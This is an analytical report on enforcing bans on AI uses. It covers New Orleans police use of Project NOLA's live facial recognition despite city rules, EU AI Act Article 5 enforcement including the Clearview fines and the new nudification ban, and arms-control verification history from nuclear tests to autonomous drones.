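New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, after its police admitted hiding their use of the technology from the city council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition searches when investigating such crimes, Police Magazine (2022) reported. The following month, the council added reporting requirements but did not require a judge to approve searches, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The ACLU of Louisiana had warned that the new rules would not ensure that the public found out if police broke them.

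The 2022 rules allow searches for specific suspects but forbid using facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool". Officers must send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners must agree on a match. The police must then report the details to the council. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often failed to identify anyone. By May 2025 it had helped in only one case that led to an arrest.

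Meanwhile, officers had found a faster method, which was to use alerts from Project NOLA. This non-profit, run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, manages a network of cameras on homes, bars, churches and other buildings. From early 2023, more than 200 of them could recognise faces. When a camera matched somebody to Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing.

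The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement in May 2025. Project NOLA had claimed on Facebook that its facial recognition cameras played a part in at least 34 arrests. The police left all the cases that the Post identified out of their mandatory reports to the council. For most of the arrests with detailed records, the police reports also did not mention facial recognition.

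One case shows how little a defendant might learn from the police file. A detective investigating a mobile phone theft sent Lagarde pictures of the suspect. Project NOLA found better footage by searching for the man's clothes, then used facial recognition to suggest a name. After police obtained a warrant, Lagarde added the man to the watch list. A few days later, the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted officers, who arrested him. The police report said that Lagarde had helped identify the suspect, but not that he had used facial recognition, either to identify the man or to find him.

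Some city officials deny that any of this broke the rules. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a call from Lagarde to a tip from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. The comparison fits unsolicited tips, but it fits less well in the many cases where police approached Lagarde first. A neighbour also does not check everyone who walks past against a list of suspects.

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had told Project NOLA on 8 April 2025 to switch off the alerts until she was sure they were legal. The Post had begun asking for records about them in February. During the pause, Lagarde said, his staff still told police by phone, text and email where wanted people were. State police and federal agencies, which the city's rules do not bind, kept receiving alerts directly. When ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, state police sent Project NOLA their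 details, and the cameras found two of them in under ten minutes, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition*. Police arrested one. Kirkpatrick cited the episode as proof of how much the technology was needed.

Two council members then proposed to legalise live recognition for missing-person searches and for investigating 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The plan ran into trouble because a new state law made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration authorities, so the city might have had to hand over data from the system despite promising not to (French, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, 2025). After several postponements, one of the sponsors withdrew the proposal in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The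 council never authorised the system, partly because of anger at the police but also because of fear of immigration raids.

*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that his system could locate suspects. The researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained the emails through public records requests and filed a complaint against the officers. The police dismissed it on the grounds that asking Project NOLA for help was not a "use" of facial recognition. Wollenweber has received no records from after that month. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice probably continued into 2026, but acknowledges he has no proof.

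It is less clear whether officers got their automatic alerts back. Lagarde restored the department's remote access to his cameras after meeting Kirkpatrick on 4 November, but Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that the facial recognition alerts remained off. In December, Lagarde said he was sending the police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for. If the rules apply only when police request a search, continuing tips like these give them much of the benefit of a search without a request.

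An undated draft of the police department's policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would require officers to log any request to an "outside entity". It would also give the department a new power to use facial recognition to locate people in a range of cases.

Project NOLA was still advertising automatic alerts for "blacklisted" people in summer 2026, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that on 31 August the city said it would not apply for money from a $300 million federal programme that pays for police technology in return for help with deportations. That decision ruled out one source of new equipment but did not affect the private cameras. As of early December 2026, the council has not authorised live recognition,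 and no penalty for the earlier use is publicly known.

### Did the bans fail?

The bans have not held as rules that police follow without anyone checking. New Orleans repealed its ban, and officers then broke the looser rules that replaced it. San Francisco and Austin kept their bans, but officers there asked other police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. Under the test used for the eight predictions, a red line lasts only if those it binds comply or face penalties, and none of these three cities clearly passes.

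San Francisco also had no fine to impose and is not known to have punished anyone, so its officers had little to deter them even if they were sure to be caught. Police also had more to gain from breaking the rules than it might seem. In New Orleans, the legal method had helped with one arrest, while the operator of the forbidden one claimed 34 arrests.

A more favourable reading is that outsiders found the breaches without the help of inspectors. The 2020 search in San Francisco came to light in a criminal case. Much of the rest came out through records requests and leaked or released emails, and reporters got a list of arrests to look into from Project NOLA's boasts on Facebook. Exposure also had some effect, since Kirkpatrick paused the alerts within about two months of the Post's first request for records.

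But this evidence came mainly from documents, many of which the police held and were reluctant to release, and very little came from people watching the street. San Francisco's records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had broken state and local law by failing to respond properly to requests from the EFF, a digital rights group, about facial recognition and the regional intelligence centre. Wollenweber reports in The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (2025) that New Orleans police told him they had no records of matches that Project NOLA had described in public. The claim's second premise, that public conduct leaves evidence outsiders can easily get, therefore looks too strong. The evidence was often hard to get, and outsiders needed legal rights and, in some cases, years of persistence.

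Two of the ratings for live recognition in the table of predictions also now look too high. One was based on the assumption that people whom police stopped, and their lawyers, would notice a breach, but many of them had no way of knowing that software had picked them out. The other was based on the assumption that whoever runs the cameras would be responsible. In New Orleans, a private group that the rules did not bind ran the cameras, and investigators had to show separately what the police had done. Reducing both ratings to "partly" would put live recognition third, behind face scraping.

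The best evidence that the bans have worked is that live facial recognition has remained rare in American cities. Stanley knows of only three small jurisdictions that had deployed it in recent years before the New Orleans system became public, and two of them quickly backed off. Chicago and Detroit invested in similar technology but never turned it on after realising how much opposition it would provoke. But the bans explain only part of this. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried live scanning in 2001 and stopped because it did not work, and other cities avoided it for most of the next two decades, before any of the bans existed. Fear of a public backlash seems to have restrained police with or without a ban, which suggests that visibility can matter even without a law.

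Observability could also explain why officers were readier to break the bans for searches of still images than for live scanning. Police who want to scan a whole district must keep many cameras running, which makes exposure more likely, while a detective who wants one search needs only a helpful colleague in the next town. But still searches are also cheaper and more useful in ordinary investigations, and officers may have been readier to break that part of the bans for those reasons instead.

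### The breaches that nobody found

Nobody has a full count of the forbidden searches, so nobody knows what share has been discovered. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a search that leads to an arrest is easier to discover. It may involve a defendant and a lawyer and produce a court file, while the only record of a search that finds nobody may be an email.

Even when a facial recognition search leads to an arrest, the police report often doesn't mention it. The Markup reports that Miami police identified protesters with facial recognition but wrote only that they had used "investigative means". The protesters' lawyers learned this from journalists. Suppose, for illustration, that police run 1,000 forbidden searches, that 5% lead to an arrest and that one arrest report in five mentions the software. Court files would then reveal ten of the searches, or 1%.

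The reports to the New Orleans council included none of the 34 arrests that Project NOLA claimed. If each arrest had had a one-in-ten chance of being reported, the chance of missing all 34 would have been only about 3%. The omissions were probably not random, since police who think a request to Lagarde isn't a "use" of facial recognition would report none of the resulting arrests. More frequent reports on the same terms would therefore probably not have helped.

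The true number of arrests could be much higher than 34. Lagarde told the Post he publicises only a small fraction of his successful matches. If he publicised one arrest in ten, the total would be around 340. But a police sergeant said Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role, so some of the 34 might not count as breaches.

Lagarde says he takes a case number for every facial recognition request from the police. With those case numbers, an auditor could check each request against the police file and count how many went unreported. Lagarde has said he plans to publish the number of requests from each agency, but Project NOLA is a private organisation, and the public records laws that bind the police generally don't cover it.

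## How well are the European Union's bans on AI uses being enforced?

As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have fined anyone under the AI Act's bans. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the EU-wide rules for enforcing them have applied only since 2 August 2026. The Act still allows a comparison between visible and hidden uses that American cities do not, because it sets the same maximum fine for both, whereas San Francisco's ban had no fine behind it. Among the banned uses, apps that make fake nude images from people's photographs have victims who complain, while software that reads employees' moods may leave no trace outside the employer's computers.

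### What Article 5 forbids

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (2024), on 13 June 2024. Its Article 5 began with eight bans, and an amending law added a ninth in 2026. With various qualifications, it forbids AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect
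- score people on their social behaviour and so lead to unjustified treatment
- predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them
- build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sort people by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
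- identify people in public places in real time for the police
- generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Most of these bans cover selling a system as well as using it, so a regulator can pursue one supplier instead of thousands of customers. The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office enforces, are not bans.

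The ban on live facial recognition applies only to police use and has several exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start scanning and apply for approval within 24 hours. They must also report each use to the national supervisors. New Orleans also had a reporting rule, but its police left the relevant cases out of their reports. Searching recorded footage later is allowed under the looser rules for "high-risk" systems.

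The maximum fine for breaking one of the bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €1.4 million. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and how much. In some countries, the ban on live facial recognition may therefore carry no larger a financial penalty than San Francisco's ban.

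### Eighteen months without inspectors

The Act's provisions on penalties took effect on 2 August 2025. Member states were supposed to have appointed their supervisors by then, but many missed the deadline. The bans were already law, so anyone harmed by a forbidden system could go to a national court, though this only helps people who know that a system has been used on them.

Hungary tested the ban on live facial recognition in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who went anyway. Attending carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Civil liberties groups told the European Commission that this breached Article 5, because attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes that the exceptions cover.

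The legal dispute is about whether Hungary's searches happen in "real time". Hungarian police send pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. This looks more like a search of still images than a live one, but the Act's definition of "real time" includes short delays, so that police can't get round the ban by waiting a few minutes. The policy was easy to discover because parliament published it, but outsiders can't easily find out how quickly the institute returns a name, which may decide whether the policy is illegal. A huge crowd marched on 28 June 2025, and police later said they would not take action against participants. The Commission is not publicly known to have ruled on the groups' objection.

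The European Commission published its first official review of the bans on 20 May 2026, before EU-wide enforcement had begun. The *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that there was too little practical experience to judge the bans, and noted that member states were still appointing their authorities. Its evidence was also months old, because the Commission had consulted member states in May and June 2025 and the public that June and July, and its records of AI incidents covered January 2024 to May 2025. The bans applied for only the last four of those 17 months.

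Those records came from a database that the OECD compiles mainly from news reports. The Commission picked out about 30% of the database's 3,791 incidents for closer analysis. About two thirds of these, or roughly 750, fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to raise the question of a new ban. Many of them were not breaches, because they happened outside Europe, happened before the bans applied or involved practices that the Act did not forbid. The incidents that did seem to fall under existing bans included emotion recognition at work, so journalists find at least some cases of this practice, but the database can't show how many they miss.

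Visibility also affected which new bans the Commission was willing to consider. The Commission looks for evidence of a harmful practice that neither Article 5 nor other EU law adequately covers. Sexual deepfakes easily met this standard. The Commission found many incidents that raised questions under Article 5. It decided that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover these images because the systems that make them do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

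By contrast, several respondents to the public consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were inadequate. But migrants are unlikely to find out that software scored their interviews, so such evidence may be scarce even if the harm is common. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, which is probably the closest anyone consulted came to proposing a limit on dangerous capabilities. The Commission thought existing law covered the risk and marked it for monitoring.

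### A new ban in under a year

The ninth ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature within weeks, and in late January the Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms.

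EU lawmakers added the ban on sexual images to an existing bill amending the AI Act that was otherwise mostly deregulatory. The Commission had proposed the bill in November 2025, largely to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. The preamble of the amending law, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), describes targeted changes to make the Act simpler to apply and to enable innovation. Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026) reports that the Parliament had backed the new timetable by mid-June. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

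The new ban took about 11 months from the scandal, whereas the original eight took almost four years from the Commission's first proposal in April 2021. Part of the difference is that a bill was already moving through the Parliament, so lawmakers only had to add to it. Lack of opposition, as well as visibility, may also explain the speed. Hardly anyone will defend software that makes sexual images of children, and no country fears falling behind in making it. A practice that was just as visible but worth billions to European industry would probably have met more resistance.

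The ban also blurs the line between a use ban and a capability limit. In its review, the Commission said the gap in the law covered systems "intended or capable of generating" such images. An app sold for undressing people is clearly intended to generate them, while a general image generator may only be capable of it. If regulators apply the ban to general image generators that lack adequate safeguards, they will in effect be limiting a capability, though they can test for it by opening an account and trying to generate such an image.

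The ban has been in force for only three days, too short to judge compliance. An earlier case suggests it may be hard to enforce against offshore companies. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered Clothoff, an app that undresses people in photographs, to stop processing Italians' data. Anyone could see what the app did, but the company behind it was based in the British Virgin Islands, where an Italian regulator has few ways to collect a fine. Measures against app stores, payment companies and internet providers may therefore work better than fines. Enforcement against X is easier because it has European users and advertisers to lose.

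### Clearview AI and the limits of a fine

Regulators have had much longer to deal with face scraping. The American company Clearview AI runs the database of scraped faces that a Leander police officer searched on behalf of colleagues in Austin. Police upload a photo of a face and get matching photos with links to their sources. European regulators learned what the company was doing from press reports and complaints, some from people who had asked Clearview what data it held on them.

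The fines so far have come under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and not under the AI Act:

| Country | Date announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

These penalties total €95.7 million, and no authority is publicly known to have collected any of it. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It also kept scraping, and its database grew from about 3 billion photographs in early 2020 to more than 30 billion when the Dutch authority fined it. By October 2025 it held more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

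Clearview did almost nothing to hide its face scraping and advertised the size of its database. Four authorities identified it as responsible and concluded that it had committed a breach. The expected fine is q × i × F, where q is the chance of detection, i is the share of detected breaches punished, and F is the size of the fine. For Clearview, q was close to 1 and F was large for a company of its size, but i was close to zero, so the expected fine for continuing was also close to zero. The prediction that put face scraping third among the eight red lines did not account for whether a regulator could enforce a penalty against the violator.

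The AI Act may do little to change this. Its maximum fine for a small company could be well below the fines GDPR authorities have already imposed. The Act also applies to foreign companies mainly when they put a system on the EU market or when people in the EU use the system's output, and Clearview says it has no customers there. The Act might therefore not cover an American company that scrapes images of Europeans' faces for American police.

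The fines look more effective if the aim was to keep Clearview out of Europe. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, in 2021 because officers had used the software, and a Swedish police force can't ignore a Swedish regulator. If Clearview is right that it has no EU customers, regulators have closed the European market to it, although they have not protected Europeans' photographs. The Dutch authority also said it was examining whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, and in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could make it risky for the directors to travel to Europe.

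### Emotion recognition at work

Regulators in Europe can easily fine employers for using emotion recognition, but finding out which employers use it is harder. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a summary by Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), explains that the ban covers software that infers emotions such as joy, sorrow or embarrassment from biometric data like a voice or facial expression. Physical states such as tiredness and pain do not count as emotions. The ban exempts systems meant for medical or safety purposes, an exception that the agency's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* quotes from the Act.

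If call-centre software analyses the pitch, speed and pauses of an employee's voice and labels her irritated, her employer is probably breaking the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. Labelling her tired would not break this ban. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 also exclude software that detects anger in customers' voices and software that reads emotions only from written text. The employee hears the same thing in her headset in all four cases, so an inspector needs the software's settings and output to tell them apart.

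Denmark was one of the first countries to start enforcing the bans. Its enforcement law has been in force since 2 August 2025 and so far covers only the bans in Article 5, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the agency supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, and the Danish data protection authority supervises those on crime prediction and biometric sorting. Denmark's opt-out from EU justice policy exempts its police from the ban on live facial recognition, one of the most contested bans.

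In September 2026 the agency announced that it had finished its first checks for forbidden AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The checks covered telemarketing, among other industries, and no resulting fine is publicly known. Telemarketing is a sensible place to look because call centres routinely record and analyse their employees' voices, and a sales script that adapts to a vulnerable customer could raise questions under the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

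Inspectors can establish more if they can examine the software itself. A company's written answers may be wrong because it misunderstands its supplier's product or deliberately leaves out the forbidden function. Danish inspectors have stronger tools. A bill published on Retsinformation, Denmark's official legal database, provides for on-site technical examinations of AI systems, orders to companies and the publication of decisions. In the table of predictions, this ban has a "no" for proof without the violator's cooperation. The power to examine an employer's systems makes that cooperation much less important, although staff could still switch off a function or delete records before inspectors arrive.

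Inspectors still have to pick the right employers. Suppose an agency examines 50 of 5,000 large workplaces that use voice or video analysis each year, and always finds a breach if there is one. With a 1% chance of detection and a maximum fine of 7% of turnover, the ban deters an employer only if it expects to gain less than 0.07% of its turnover from breaking the ban, or €7 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. That might be enough to deter most companies, because scoring employees' moods is unlikely to be worth much to them, and the Danish agency itself gives the unreliability of such software as a reason for the ban.

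A Hungarian case from before the AI Act shows that regulators can punish this kind of hidden use. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000 at the time, for using AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls. The software looked for signs of emotion, and the bank used the results to monitor service quality and decide which customers to call back. Callers could not have heard the analysis. The case does not show how many other companies were doing the same, and since the software mainly assessed customers, much of what it did might not breach Article 5 today. But the bank had a licence and branches in Hungary, so it could not disregard the regulator as Clearview has done.

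## What does arms control show about visible and hidden breaches?

Arms control tests the claim about visible and hidden breaches under heavier competitive pressure than city or EU law does. States may have strong reasons to cheat if a weapon could decide a war. They also admit foreign inspectors only when they choose to, whereas Danish inspectors can examine an employer's software without the employer's consent.

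### How inspections can make an agreement impossible

States spend heavily on weapons even when a deal to limit them would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can remove this fear by letting its rival inspect it, but that an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learnt than keep the deal.

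In their model, one state can arm, and its rival can respond by arming too, by going to war or by offering concessions in return for restraint. If the rival relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

d[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

As in the repeated game between two laboratories, d is the weight on the next round. λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one round, and t is the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, G is the gain from getting the weapon, and k is the cost of one round's work on it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the rival can offer for restraint, multiplied by the chance that a side that cheats loses it. That side loses the reward even if its effort succeeds, because the model assumes that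 nobody can keep a finished weapon secret.

The rival must watch much more closely for weapons that a state can build quickly. For example, with d = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the rival must detect about 10% of unfinished efforts if secret arming has a 10% chance of success per round. It must detect 31% if the chance of success is 20%, and 91% if it is 40%.

Inspections raise t, but they also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would do better to attack than to keep compensating the other side for restraint. The other side expects this and refuses inspections. A deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is below that level. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, some deal always works, however strong the temptation to cheat. In the repeated game, by contrast,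 some prizes were so large that no monitoring could deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman's result is more hopeful because their states can compensate each other for restraint, and because their rounds are so short that a rival can respond before much arming has happened. Both assumptions could fail in a race between AI developers.

The evidence comes from three arms competitions that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies and journalists could watch. They did not limit military aircraft, because a factory for civilian planes could soon switch to bombers and only inspectors could have verified a limit. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks were low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of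 the cupboard".

In the most troubling case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's own security, because the office that concealed the weapons also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI laboratory that turns inspectors away might likewise be protecting something other than a forbidden model.

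These histories are convincing evidence that the trade-off is one obstacle to arms control, but they don't show how often it is the decisive one. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and judged how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it. An official who dislikes a treaty may raise spying as a convenient objection. The 40% figure measures the size of the competitions, not the share of spending that better monitoring could have prevented.

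### Which technologies states have managed to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) extend the argument by asking why states can limit some technologies and not others. They point to two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, for example, but a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might pick up.

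They compiled a list of 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves. Some changed so much over time that they count more than once, which gives 29 episodes:

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16, including 3 where victors imposed limits | Warships |
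| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row a "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

They find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one and neutral evidence in the other five. That tally is a little generous, because they rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They also expect only "modest" prospects in the middle two rows, so a failed negotiation over early rockets and a successful one over chemical weapons both count as strong support. The most useful comparison is between modern biological and chemical technology, which they rate identically: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, military use is narrow and civilian use is wide. Yet they put only biology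 in the dead zone, so the two features can't explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

The two papers also give different explanations for why the superpowers, which failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, agreed on limits without inspections in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. Civilian space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads while missiles moved into underground silos, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. If the second explanation is even partly right, changes in how people build and deploy a technology can make a hidden breach visible, even without better surveillance.

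Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They suggest that states focus "more on managing behaviors than on limiting capabilities", although a state could then respond only after the damage was done. This suggestion is close to the claim that bans on visible uses are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. But their forecast about AI goes beyond their data, because they left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

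### Nuclear tests above and below ground

The 1963 test ban seems at first to be a very good example of how much easier it is to enforce a ban on visible activities. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. They left out underground tests. Seismographs could detect many of these but could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, was offering three.

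The superpowers never openly resumed testing in the atmosphere, but they carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. They gave up much less than they would have under a ban on all tests, because they could keep developing weapons underground. The treaty also ended the fallout that had alarmed their own citizens. France and China, which would have given up more, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty may therefore have succeeded as much because the superpowers had little reason to break it as because violations were easy to detect.

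Even a nuclear explosion in the open air can be hard to attribute. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of such an explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, but a White House panel thought the flash was probably not nuclear. No state faced a penalty.

Better detection of underground nuclear tests has not been enough to ban them. The worldwide monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. Yet the treaty has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

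### Germs, gas and inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But a state that suspects a breach can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees, hiding much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

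In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to investigate. In 1989 a defector told British intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and, although their hosts obstructed them, left convinced that the programme was offensive. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. What the experts learned from their visits suggests that a right to inspect would have made a difference.

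This case is the best historical support for the claim's third premise, that hidden capabilities leave outsiders with little evidence. The breach left traces, including dozens of deaths, but for more than a decade nobody could use them to prove it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons are harder to find. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Britain blames Russia, another member, for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denies responsibility. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

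No member of the chemical treaty is known to have run a secret programme as large as the Soviet biological one. Inspections may be one reason, but by 1997 many armies had also lost interest in chemical weapons.

Syria's chemical attacks are awkward for the claim, because they visibly broke one of the world's best-known bans. Survivors and doctors described them, videos circulated within hours, and investigators named the force responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, but a year later Syrian forces dropped chlorine on Douma. With Russia as a powerful ally, the Syrian government stayed in power for another seven years.

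### How inspectors checked a sealed missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the strongest evidence that states can verify compliance with a ban even when breaches are hidden. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Nobody could mistake such a missile for civilian equipment, but its mobile launcher could move at night and avoid detection by satellites, so verification required inspectors.

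American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth technology. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections. A narrower scheme made the treaty possible. It gave inspectors continuous access to only one missile plant, where they used a sensor to check what left. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

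Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they used a detector to tell the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. This let inspectors identify a missile without learning how it worked. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

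Better techniques were only part of the explanation, because Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds of talks. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that the question of whether adversaries are willing to negotiate comes before the question of how to enforce an agreement. Even a good detector would not have helped if the Soviet government had not wanted a treaty.

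Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The inspectors might well have missed this breach even if they had stayed, because their job was to check declared sites and older missiles. The treaty shows that outsiders can verify something hidden when both sides agree on what to look for and where, but not that they can find any forbidden weapon anywhere.

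### Who chose the target?

Witnesses can see a drone strike, but not whether a person chose the target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a government experts' draft under discussion in Geneva, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The same drone may be able to strike a target chosen by an operator on one flight and by software on the next.

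In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones the year before, and said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel had pictures of the wreckage but did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said that a human operator always chooses the target. Evidence from jamming also leaves open who chose the target. If a drone continues towards a vehicle after jamming has cut its radio link, nobody is steering it, but an operator may have selected the vehicle beforehand.

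Autonomous drones reverse the usual pattern, in which uses are easier to observe than capabilities. An army that captures an enemy drone can study its software and learn what the drone can do. To learn who chose a particular target, and how carefully, the army would still need the enemy's command records. A ban on possessing autonomous drones might therefore be easier to verify than a ban on using them autonomously, at least once a few had been captured.

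States are still a long way from either ban. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to hold further talks to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because all 128 members have to agree, the outcome leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. That would avoid the veto, but some of the largest arms producers would probably not take part.

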